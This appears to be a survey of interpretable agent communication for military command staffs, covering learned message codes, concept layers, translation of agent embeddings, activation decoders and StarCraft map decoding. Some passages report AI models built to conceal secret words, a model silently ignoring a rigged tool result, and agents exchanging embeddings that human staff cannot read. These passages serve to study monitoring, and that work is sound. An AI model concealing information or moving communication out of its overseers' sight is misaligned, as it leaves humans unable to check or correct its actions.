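| Messages | Easy junction, success | Medium junction, success | Search on 5×5 grid, reward | Search on 10×10 grid, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted vectors | 99.3% | 99.7% | 2.25 | 7.64 |
| Prototype tokens | 99.3% | 95.9% | 2.18 | 7.13 |
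| Prototype tokens, limited sending | 98.3% | 94.7% | 2.07 | 7.22 |

Karten and colleagues describe the success rates with and without prototypes as similar. But in the medium junction, failures, which are collisions, rose from 3 to 41 in 1,000 with prototypes. Training with prototypes also took longer to converge, at 199 passes instead of 101 in the easy junction and 927 instead of 675 in the medium one. The results cover three training runs, and the comparison doesn't include the spread between them.

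To limit messages, training first lets agents transmit at every step, then reduces their reward when they depart from a message budget. In the medium junction, agents that transmitted at about a quarter of the steps still succeeded 93.1% of the time. This might suit a force that wants to keep radio traffic low, but training never reached the budget when the settings were outside carefully tuned ranges.

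Forcing agents to use discrete symbols does not guarantee a useful code. In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025), an observer used three-letter strings to guide a rescuer to a survivor on a nine-square grid. There were 27 possible strings for the nine squares, yet the observer learned to indicate only two regions of the grid. Bhardwaj trained the two agents separately, so a string could gain a meaning only after it happened to coincide with a successful rescue.

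### Layers of named concepts

With a *concept layer*, experts choose the meanings before training and the network learns to calculate them, whereas people have to work out what a prototype token means after training. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a game of tag between teams of two, three or five robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders win if they tag every attacker or if time runs out. Only the defenders learn, while the attackers approach from the left, from the right or at random.

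The experimenters chose five concepts: whether an opponent is within tagging range, which of the three strategies the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue, and the direction and distance of each opponent. One step of a defender's calculation is:

x = E(o)  ĉ = C(x)  a = π(ĉ, r)

The encoder E produces an ordinary embedding x, from which the concept layer C estimates the concepts, ĉ. The policy π acts on these estimates and an optional *residual* r, a set of unnamed numbers that carries other information from x. The "hard" version has no residual, so in a two-a-side game the policy receives only 13 numbers, all with known meanings. The "soft" version has nine concept numbers, which leave out direction and distance, and 23 unnamed ones. Zabounidis and colleagues add a step that reduces the correlation between the concept numbers and the residual, although concept layers can still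 leak information that their labels don't cover.

At every step, a program labels each concept with its correct value and compares that label with the network's estimate. Training maximises the usual reinforcement learning objective minus the total concept error. The error is the squared difference for distances and angles, and for categories it is a measure designed for cases where some categories are much rarer than others.

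Like the ground truth for the StarCraft decoder, these labels are easy to obtain only in a simulator. The experimenters knew the attackers' strategy because they had written it, but nobody on a battlefield has a reliable record of the enemy's intentions at each moment. Labelling by hand would also be slow. Each model trained for 10 million time steps, which would take a person about 116 days to label at one step per second without a break. Work on label-efficient training, such as *LICORICE* (2024), aims to reduce the number of labels needed. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues research on the design itself.

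In simulation, the concept layer helped the defenders:

| Team size | All concepts, no residual | Some concepts plus residual | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 3 against 3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 5 against 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The figures are win rates from two training runs per model. Part of the gap arose because the ordinary network trained badly. It learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever the attackers did. The benefit of the concepts would probably have looked smaller against a stronger baseline.

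The concept list also has to contain everything the policy needs. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed direction and distance from the hard version, its win rate fell from 0.83 to 0.23 with two robots a side and from 0.74 to 0.27 with three. Adding a residual to the shortened list raised the two-a-side win rate to 0.51, but it also added 23 numbers that no operator can interpret. Similarly, if the designers of the ground vehicle left the condition of the road surface off their list, the vehicle would either ignore mud or respond to it through numbers that have no names.

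The named values influenced the agents' behaviour. When the experimenters forced the range concept to "in range", agents tried to tag far more often, and when they forced both defenders to pursue the same opponent, the team won less often. An officer reading those values would have learned something about why the robots acted as they did.

When the experimenters transferred the hard version to four small physical robots without further training, it won only 25% of 20 games, compared with 35% for the network without concepts. Its choice of opponent was wrong 92% of the time and its estimate of the attackers' strategy 53% of the time. When a program overwrote every concept with the correct value at every step, the win rate rose to 95%. The errors therefore lay mainly in the part of the network that estimates the concepts.

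Correcting only some concepts had less predictable effects. The robots won 80% of games when the program corrected only direction and distance, and 60% when it also corrected range and target but not strategy. With 20 games in each condition, this difference could be chance, but Zabounidis and colleagues found that correcting range and target made the strategy estimates worse. No staff officer could correct every value at every step as the program did, so corrections in practice would be partial. In the soft version, correcting the named concepts didn't help, perhaps because the errors also affected the residual, which nobody could correct.

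### Commands and game states in one space

Words have the advantage that people already know them. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes an early way to train agents to use them. Two agents played a game in which one, the sender, used symbols to indicate a picture to the other. The sender also practised naming pictures with their conventional labels. Many of the symbols in the game then corresponded directly to ordinary words.

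The US Army Research Laboratory tried a related approach in StarCraft II five years before its work with SRI on the common picture. In *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) built a *mutual embedding*, a single space that contains both sentences and game states. They wanted people to guide an agent's training by narrating intermediate goals. They tested it in a small game where the agent earns a reward only for producing marines, which requires a long chain of steps that an untrained agent rarely completes by chance.

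One network turns two successive frames of the game, including its map layers and resource counts, into 256 numbers. A second network converts each word of a command into a vector and combines the vectors into another 256 numbers. Training aims to place "build a supply depot" close to states in which the agent has just built one and away from other states. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, the error for one pair is:

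(‖s − c‖ − y)²

Here s is the state's embedding, c is the command's embedding, and ‖s − c‖ is the distance between them. The label y must be 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't, although the paper doesn't specify this and many readers would assume the reverse. The error is smallest at a distance of 0 when y = 0 and at a distance of 1 when y = 1, so the reverse labels would push matching pairs apart. This reading also fits the test, in which the model counts a pair as matching if the distance is at most 0.5. For mismatched pairs, the formula penalises any distance above 1, so it doesn't push them as far apart as possible, although the paper's description suggests that it does.

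Waytowich and colleagues used rules to label game states. They let an agent play at random and tracked, for instance, the number of screen pixels that belonged to supply depots. When that number rose, the program labelled the state as satisfying "build a supply depot". This produced 10,000 states for each of five commands, or 50,000 matching pairs of states and commands. The full set also had 50,000 mismatched pairs and 50,000 states that satisfied none of the commands. People did not have to label the states by hand, but somebody had to write a detector for each command, which would be much harder for "secure the crossing" than for "build a supply depot".

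The model classified 80.40% of test samples correctly. A model that always answered "no match" would have scored 67% if the states that satisfied no command counted as mismatches and the test set had the same mix. Accuracy on the training data was 95.61%, so the network had partly memorised its examples. The paper's plot of the embedding uses the training data, so the clear separation it shows between the five commands gives too favourable an impression.

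Waytowich and colleagues expected the space to cope with new wording, such as "construct" in place of "build", but did not report a test of this. They also left training an agent with these narrations to later work. They showed that a network can link five fixed sentences to recognisable events in a complicated game, but a command staff would need it to handle sentences that nobody had listed in advance.

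### Agents that exchange words

In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) got their sentences by having copies of GPT-4, a large language model, play team games through a text interface. They recorded each copy's observations, actions and messages, which gave between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per game. A commercial embedding service then converted each message into 256 numbers.

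The agents that learn by reinforcement also send 256 numbers. When an agent's observation and action match a recorded example, training pushes its message towards the embedding of the sentence that GPT-4 sent in that situation:

total error = reinforcement error + λ(1 − cos(m, h))

In this formula, m is the agent's message, h is the embedding of the recorded sentence, and cos is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the weight λ is too high, the agents fail to learn the task, and if it is too low, their messages do not resemble language.

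To translate a message for a human reader, the system searches roughly 2,000 recorded messages and shows the sentence with the most similar embedding. It does not compose new sentences, and the closest match can be wrong. When prey appeared in four places the agents had not encountered in training, the average similarity was about 0.8. The example message for prey at square (1,1) puts it at (1,0), yet its similarity score is as high as those of the correct examples. A similar error in a command setting would give a staff officer a fluent sentence with the wrong grid reference.

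The agents' messages were also less like GPT-4's when reference sentences covered fewer situations. On a 10-by-10 grid, Li and colleagues supplied references for only some situations and measured the similarity in the rest. It was 0.67 when 75% of situations had references, 0.30 when 50% did and 0.19 when 25% did.

In two versions of a search on a 5-by-5 grid, the language-trained agents did about as well as the best comparison system. In a bomb-disposal task, they finished in fewer steps than all the comparison systems. Their messages in that task include requests, such as "Bravo; please move to Room 3", and reports of what an agent has seen. This kind of language can express intent, which the decoded StarCraft picture does not show.

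Li and colleagues also tested teams of two language-trained agents and one GPT-4 agent, which stood in for a human. These teams needed an average of 8.5 and 15.5 steps in the two searches, compared with 10.3 and 17.5 for teams whose trained agents used Lin and colleagues' autoencoded messages, which GPT-4 could not understand. In bomb disposal, the teams with language-trained agents were slower, averaging 23.2 steps compared with 20.3. With 24 games per condition and standard deviations of 4.6 to 10.6 steps, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance. GPT-4 also probably understood the language-trained agents more easily than a person would, because much the same model had written the phrasebook.

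In the same paper, Li and colleagues tested whether agents in the harder grid search sent similar messages from nearby locations. The correlation between message similarity and closeness of location was 0.67 for language-trained agents, 0.54 for agents that sent unrestricted vectors and learned only from rewards, and 0.35, with a spread of 0.35, for agents that used prototypes. Prototypes evidently do not guarantee the orderly arrangement that Karten and colleagues found, and agents can develop one without them.

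In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) had their agents send actual words. The researchers chose 6 to 11 words for each of five tasks, such as "prey", "north" and "centre", and wrote rules that describe any observation in those words. An agent learns to produce the description from what it sees, much as image-captioning software does. It also learns to interpret incoming words by matching descriptions with observations, an idea close to the Army laboratory's mutual embedding. Both kinds of learning adjust the encoder that the policy uses.

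These agents outperformed every comparison system in all five tasks, over seven training runs each. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, while the comparison systems sent 2 or 4 real numbers per message. One comparison system was a version of Li and colleagues' method that used messages of 4 numbers instead of 256, which may have handicapped it.

In a hunting task on an 18-by-18 grid, agents that had learned to describe the scene did better than agents that had not, even when none of them could communicate. Learning to describe the scene apparently led the encoder to extract useful features. Agents that exchanged raw observations did worse than those that exchanged words, although raw observations contain more information.

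The training also made the embeddings more orderly. Toquebiau and colleagues grouped embeddings by the description of the scene and calculated a *silhouette score*, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated and is near 0 when they overlap. Their agents scored 0.59, compared with 0.06 for the version of Li and colleagues' method. In every run, the groups for north, south, east and west lay around the one for the centre, as on a map. The test favours Toquebiau and colleagues' method somewhat, because the groups are based on the descriptions its agents had learned to produce.

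Fixed words also helped agents from separate training runs work together, which matters to a force with equipment from several suppliers. When Toquebiau and colleagues formed teams from such agents, the performance of the teams using words fell only moderately and remained the best. Teams using codes the agents had invented declined more clearly, probably in part because their members had learned different codes.

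The experimenters also inserted their own messages, such as "north", while agents moved around an empty arena. The agents became more likely to head in the direction named, though the effect of "west" was less clear because they already tended to go that way.

### Expressiveness, labels and performance compared

| Design | What it can express | Labels needed | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
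| Prototype tokens (Karten and colleagues) | Nine patches of an 81-square grid | None in training, but people must work out the meanings later | Success unchanged in the easy junction, down from 99.7% to 95.9% in the medium one |
| Named concepts (Zabounidis and colleagues) | Five kinds of fact, with exact distances and angles | The true value of every concept at every training step | Wins up from 19% to 83% with the full list, but only 23% without direction and distance |
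| Small vocabulary (Toquebiau and colleagues) | Combinations of 6 to 11 words | A rule-made description of each observation | Better than all comparison systems in five tasks |
| Recorded sentences (Li and colleagues) | One of about 2,000 sentences, including requests | 1,893 to 2,550 messages from GPT-4 per game | Level with the best in two tasks, better in one |

Words aren't necessarily more precise than tokens. The five position words in the hunting task combine into nine regions, such as "north east", and Karten and colleagues also used nine tokens. Over an area nine kilometres square, nine equal regions would each be three kilometres across. That is precise enough to send a drone to look for the tank, but not to tell whether the vehicle behind the ridge is in danger. The advantage of "north east" is that the officer already knows what it means.

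The performance figures measure different things. Karten and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a restricted code, because their teams differ mainly in the form of the messages. The agents with concepts or words also received expert information that the comparison agents lacked. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's examples guided their agents' actions as well as their language. In those experiments, the restricted code may therefore have lowered performance while the extra teaching raised it by more.

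Some researchers now combine the approaches. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict among task performance, efficient communication and human interpretability. Their system uses an autoencoder to compress observations into discrete symbols, then uses text from a language model to align those symbols with human concepts. This could keep messages short without leaving people to work out the symbols' meanings afterwards, but the language model's text then determines which distinctions have names.

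All of these designs shape the agents during training. An army that buys drones with networks that are already trained would have to retrain the networks, and perhaps test the drones again from the beginning, before the drones could send messages in any of these vocabularies.

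## Translating an embedding that was not trained to be read

An army that can't retrain an agent can still train a separate model to translate the agent's embedding, if the supplier gives access to it. The agent's own networks stay the same, so its behaviour doesn't change and nobody has to test the drones again. But the embedding was trained only for the agent's task, and the translator can't recover anything that training discarded.

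### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train afterwards to predict a chosen property from an embedding. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the drone's embedding contains the fact "enemy in the north". She runs the drone through several thousand simulated flights, saves the embedding at each step, and uses the simulator's record to label it yes or no. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total s into a probability p:

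s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + b  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The embedding in the opening example is (0.12, −0.87, 0.44). With invented weights of 0.5, −2 and 1 and a constant of −1, the total is 0.06 + 1.74 + 0.44 − 1 = 1.24, which gives a probability of 0.78 that an enemy is in the north. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

The analyst then tests the probe on flights that were not used to train it. She also needs a baseline, because if the enemy was in the north on 80% of those flights, a probe with 80% accuracy may just output "yes" every time.

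A high probe score shows that the embedding contains the information, but showing that the policy uses it takes a separate test. A low score may mean that the property is missing or that it takes a form a weighted sum can't extract. Each probe also covers only one property, which somebody had to think of in advance. A staff with probes only for enemy positions would not learn from them that a road was flooded, even if the drone's embedding encoded the flooding.

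### Choosing the phrase that produces the same belief

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) built a dictionary between whole message vectors and short human phrases. "Neuralese" is their name for the messages that agents invent for themselves. Translation software for human languages can learn from documents that exist in both languages, but no such documents exist for neuralese. Andreas and colleagues therefore treated two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation.

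That belief depends on how often a speaker uses the message in each situation. By Bayes' rule,

β(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′)

Here x is a possible situation, p(x) is its probability before the message arrives, and p(z | x) is the probability that the speaker sends message z in that situation. The sum runs over all the situations. To translate z, the program looks for the human phrase h that makes this quantity smallest:

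D = Σ β(x | z) log [β(x | z) / β(x | h)]

D, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is 0 when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The full method also averages D over what the listener can already see.

In this example, three situations are equally likely beforehand: a tank at the northern crossing, a tank at the southern crossing, and no tank. The probabilities of use in the table are invented.

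| Message | Use if tank is north | Use if tank is south | Use if no tank | Listener's belief (north, south, none) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine message | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | n/a |
| "Tank north" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "Tank nearby" | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.33, 0.57, 0.10 | 0.31 |
| "All clear" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 1.29 |

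Because the situations are equally likely, each belief is a probability of use divided by its row's total. For "tank north" the total is 0.50, so the belief in a northern tank is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. This phrase has the smallest D, so it becomes the translation. It isn't exact, since the officer will be 80% sure of a northern tank when the machine's message justifies only 70%.

A more conventional method would choose the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the machine sends its message. In this example that phrase is "tank nearby", with a probability of 0.54 compared with 0.30 for "tank north". People use it often because it fits both crossings, which also makes it a poor translation of a message that mostly indicates one of them.

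A translator could match the listener's actions instead of beliefs. Andreas and colleagues rejected this approach, and they explain why with a game in which a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match a shape that only the speaker knows. The speaker's language has a word for "hexagon", while the listener's distinguishes only between shapes with few sides and shapes with many. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but translating it as "few" guarantees the right lever by misleading the listener about the shape. In a command post, a translator that matched actions might show "mines ahead" because that phrase reliably stops the vehicle, when the real threat is a tank.

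Matching beliefs still limits how much the translation can reduce performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener always chooses the best action for its belief, Andreas and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most √(2D). In the example, D is 0.045 before rounding, so the limit is 0.30, almost a third of the reward range even for a fairly good translation.

The method did poorly in its hardest test, a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other must reach their goals without colliding. Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 games between pairs of online workers, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. The researchers then gave translated machine messages to a simulated human listener, which had to pick the sender's true situation from two candidates. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 45% for the conventional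 method. The same listener was right 77% of the time with messages from human speakers, and the machine agents reached 85% with one another's messages, so translation lost most of the information.

The translations also made little difference to the driving. A learned agent and a recorded human completed 67% of games together when the agent received translations of the human's messages, and 64% when it received random translations. Results were better in two simpler games, naming colours and identifying birds. In the colour game, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated machine names than with human ones.

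Real people agreed with the simulated listener on 77% of the driving judgements, so its scores are only a rough guide to what an officer would understand. An army would also need transcripts of people describing the same kinds of situation the agents face, which simulated exercises could supply. Like the phrasebook of Li and colleagues, the program can only choose among phrases that people have already used.

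### Language models that describe activations

When an agent is built on a large language model, a translator can compose new sentences. The model computes an embedding, called an *activation*, for every *token* (a word or part of a word) at each of its many layers.

LatentQA trains a second language model to answer questions about a first model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such techniques, describes LatentQA's training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. To make a triplet, researchers might prompt the first model to talk like a pirate and save its activations. They then ask the second model a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the prompt determines the correct answer.

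Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained these decoders on a wider mixture of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and passages in which the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations. The mixture came to about a million examples. To feed in an activation v, they added it to the decoder's own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

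h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The researchers tested the resulting *activation oracles* on models that concealed information. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. On models that followed a concealed instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%, respectively. The researchers also trained models on facts about fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. It answered about 14% of questions correctly for the openly available models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained decoder scored about 5% on the open models.

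These are large improvements on hard tasks, but the oracle still names the secret word only 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and they report that it often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. In another informal test, simply prompting a model worked well for detecting its false statements, so the more complicated method may not always be worth using.

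The test with fictional people addresses a problem called *text inversion*. A decoder might reconstruct the sentence "tank sighted north of the bridge" from an activation and then answer every question from that sentence. The officer would learn only what the report said, which was already on file, and not what the agent had concluded from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that text inversion makes the decoders hard to evaluate. It also identifies faults in the LatentQA data and in the task of predicting nearby text, and proposes giving the decoder activations from several layers and tokens at once.

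Reproducing the results is also difficult. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use LatentQA's released code and trained model for a comparison. The fault may lie in the release rather than the method, since Karvonen and colleagues used the same question set successfully. Even so, a military buyer would have to get the decoder working before it could check any accuracy figures.

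### Natural language autoencoders and false descriptions

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a *natural language autoencoder* developed at Anthropic. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. Lin and colleagues' agents compressed their observations in a similar way, but into numbers instead of English.

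Both models first practise on summaries of ordinary text, after which the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Full training raises this to 60% to 80%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction goal doesn't itself require readable text. The early practice and a penalty during training keep the descriptions in fluent English. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words evidently carries most of the information.

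The descriptions have led researchers to real faults. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and a separate analysis of the network supported this account. An agent in a command post could report the enemy position it expected instead of the one a sensor had just returned. Even if the agent were right, as the model was in this test, the staff would want to know that it had disregarded the sensor.

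Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the description to refer to a mouse and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, which changed the rhyme about half the time. The description therefore captured, imperfectly, something that influenced the output.

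The same descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other tests. Some of those gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An officer could therefore put more trust in "armour near a river crossing" than in "three tanks at the northern crossing", but would need the second statement to position a vehicle.

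A false claim in a description tends to worsen the reconstruction only slightly, so reconstruction error is a weak check on whether the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. The true account of an activation produced a better reconstruction than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it did better only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Changing a single token rotated the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. A description that put the tank at the wrong crossing could differ from the correct one by a single word, and the reconstruction error would probably not reveal the mistake.

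An autoencoder that reads one layer can also miss information held at another. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used an autoencoder trained on layer 24 to look for secret words in six models. It found the words more reliably when given activations from an early layer, even though it had never trained on activations from that layer. A version that read 28 layers at once was more sensitive to information from the early layers.

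Updating the agent may not require a new translator. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on one model explained almost as much variance in lightly retrained versions of it. But explained variance measures reconstruction quality, which was a poor guide to whether individual statements were true.

### What a language model can report about itself

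A staff could also just ask the agent what it is taking into account. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which of a model's internal contents are available for such answers, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the words that the model produces at that point or later:

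scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation and J is its average effect on the model's final layer, measured over 1,000 prompts. Averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from effects specific to one sentence. The remaining steps rescale the result and convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, producing a ranked list of words or parts of words.

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high in this list just before the model answered "soccer". Replacing the soccer component of the activation with the one for rugby changed the answer to "rugby". The listed words also affect reasoning the model never writes out. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider" internally, and swapping in "ant" changed its answer from eight to six. Such swaps redirected the answer in 70% of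 50 questions of this kind.

Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's representation of a concept into the part that these word directions could express and the remainder. The expressible part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet when both changes were scaled to the same size, swapping the expressible part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. What the model can say about a concept therefore depends on a small fraction of its representation. A probe or another decoder may still be able to read the rest.

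Some information guides behaviour without passing through the reportable part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's word directions. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In a related experiment with 11 passages, the model broke lines at the correct width although the width did not appear as a number in the lens. The number appeared only when a question required it, and altering it then changed the answer.

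An agent that has handled thousands of convoys might adjust a route for the width of a road without "width" appearing in a readout of its activations. If an officer asked about the width, the question could bring it into the reportable part of those activations, so the answer would not show whether it had been there before. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the reportable part would catch every plan. They suggest that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses that part.

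The list format includes only concepts with single-token names and doesn't show how those concepts are related. In a command post, a readout of "tank", "truck", "north" and "south" would leave the officer to guess which vehicle was where.

These methods also don't transfer easily to agents like those in the StarCraft work. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models tend to form word-like representations because they take in and produce words, and that systems with other outputs may organise information differently. A StarCraft policy chooses actions and has no vocabulary for the lens to use. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the language model they describe, an advantage they would not have with the 64 numbers in a StarCraft agent's memory. For such an agent, probes and belief matching are the more obvious tools, despite the weak translations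 in the driving game.

### Language-model agents that skip the text

While some researchers try to put activations into words, others want agents to exchange them without words. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, gives several reasons why text is inefficient for machines. Much of a sentence serves grammar and continuity rather than content. A model also has to produce text one token at a time, with a full pass through its network for each, and it loses detail when it converts activations into words. A second agent then has to turn the words back into activations. Passing the activations directly would avoid both conversions.

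This argument is about computation and may not apply to radio links. A 20-word sentence takes up about 120 bytes. A single activation of 4,096 numbers, a common size in medium-sized language models, takes up 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number, nearly 70 times as much. The StarCraft agents could save bandwidth by sending embeddings because theirs contained a few dozen numbers. Language-model agents on a poor link might do better to send the sentence, unless they first compressed their activations heavily.

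*LatentRAG* (2026) measures the effect of replacing text with embeddings in one agent's private reasoning, not in messages between agents. The agent answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents, and it keeps its thoughts and search queries as embeddings instead of writing them out. The paper reports substantial efficiency gains with little or no loss of performance. This supports the survey's claim that generating text is inefficient, but it doesn't establish that two agents understand each other better through embeddings. Agents built on different models would first need a way to convert one model's activations into the other's.

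If the agents exchanged embeddings instead of text, an officer could no longer read their messages as they arrived. With text, staff can notice that one drone has sent another the wrong crossing for an expected tank, and correct the error before either drone acts. A log of embeddings would preserve the exchange, but nobody could check it without a decoder.

*LatentRAG* includes a decoder that learns during training to reconstruct the written version of each thought or query from its embedding. This training also encourages the embedding to keep that content. Decoding every message while the agents work would bring back much of the computation needed to generate text, so a force would be tempted to decode only selected messages, or to wait until something had gone wrong. If the agents began to exchange something that the written training examples never covered, the decoder could still produce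 a fluent sentence, and the staff would have no original text to compare it with.

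## Checking the decoded picture against the true situation

A simulator holds the position and health of every unit, so a tester can compare the decoded map with the truth at every step of a battle. Sur and colleagues did this for their StarCraft maps and reported "less than 5% error". This figure is a *mean squared error*, so the typical error in a position or health value can be more than four times as large. An officer would probably take it to mean that a typical value is off by less than 5%.

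### Converting the squared error

To calculate a mean squared error, the tester subtracts each true value from the decoded value, squares the differences and averages them:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (decoded value − true value)²

Squaring shrinks any fraction below 1, so an error of 0.2 contributes only 0.04. Taking the square root of the average returns the error to the original scale. If a quantity runs from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.05 has a root of about 0.22, or 22% of the range. On a battlefield ten kilometres wide, that is an error of about 2.2 kilometres from east to west, with a similar error from north to south.

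The average size of the errors is then between 5% and 22%. It would be 22% if every value were wrong by the same amount, and 5% only if one value in 20 were wrong by the whole range and the other 19 were perfect.

This conversion depends on the scale, which Sur and colleagues don't state beyond calling the error "normalized". The benchmark they build on divides every feature by its maximum value, according to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter version of the benchmark, gives the resulting range as 0 to 1. The 22% assumes that the StarCraft maps use the same range. Positions relative to an agent could instead run from −1 to 1, which would make 0.22 equal to 11% of the range.

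Sur and colleagues aimed for an error below 5% across all features. In their training results for agents without GPS, the error ends below 0.05 for position but at about 0.1 for health. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.32, so every unit's health could be off by 32 percentage points. The same error could also mean that one unit in ten appears dead when it is undamaged, or the reverse, which would matter far more to a command staff.

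An average over many units can also hide one serious mistake. TigerClaw has five blue units and six red ones. If a map placed ten of them perfectly but put the eleventh, a tank, seven kilometres from its true position, or 70% of the map's width, the mean squared error for that coordinate would be 0.49 / 11, or about 0.045, which would still meet the 5% goal.

Neither StarCraft study compares its maps with an uninformed guess. If a unit is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, a map that always shows it in the middle has a mean squared error of 0.083, so a score of 0.05 is only 40% lower. Units are often more predictable than that. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that a policy given only the elapsed time could win a non-trivial share of games in many of the benchmark's scenarios. A map based only on elapsed time might also do fairly well, and the decoder should have to beat it.

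Yu and colleagues describe an error of 0.05 as "roughly only 6 pixels in a field of view of 9 pixels". They call such maps highly accurate, but 6 is also the shooting range of units in the benchmark, so an error of that size could show an enemy as out of range when it is close enough to fire. The conversion to pixels is uncertain because they don't give the number they divide the coordinates by. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the benchmark divides distances in an agent's observations by 9, which would make 0.22 (the square root of 0.05) equal to 2 pixels. The divisor would have to be about 27 for the error in a single coordinate to equal 6 pixels.

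### Errors in the published maps

The published examples are mostly accurate for units that at least one agent can see. In one Withdrawing Attack battle, three enemies engage a friendly unit in the far east, and agents in the far west receive their positions correctly. In Air-Ground Recon, the flying scout sees the single enemy, and the map shows it in the right place. In TigerClaw, the map shows friendly units accurately, but Sur and colleagues acknowledge that enemy positions beyond visual range are inaccurate. An officer needs the map's prediction most for those enemy units, because there is no current sighting to use instead.

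Another TigerClaw map shows four red units, including artillery. Two of the four are dead in the simulation, and a live red unit is missing from the map.

Dead units probably linger on the map because the agents get little evidence of a death. The agents' inputs use zeros for both dead and unseen units, so an agent cannot tell a distant teammate or enemy from a dead one. Yu and colleagues examined the map's false positives in Air-Ground Recon and found none inside the agents' field of view, which they credit to training that keeps the map consistent with what each agent sees. The false positives outside the field of view were mostly dead units that faded after a few time steps.

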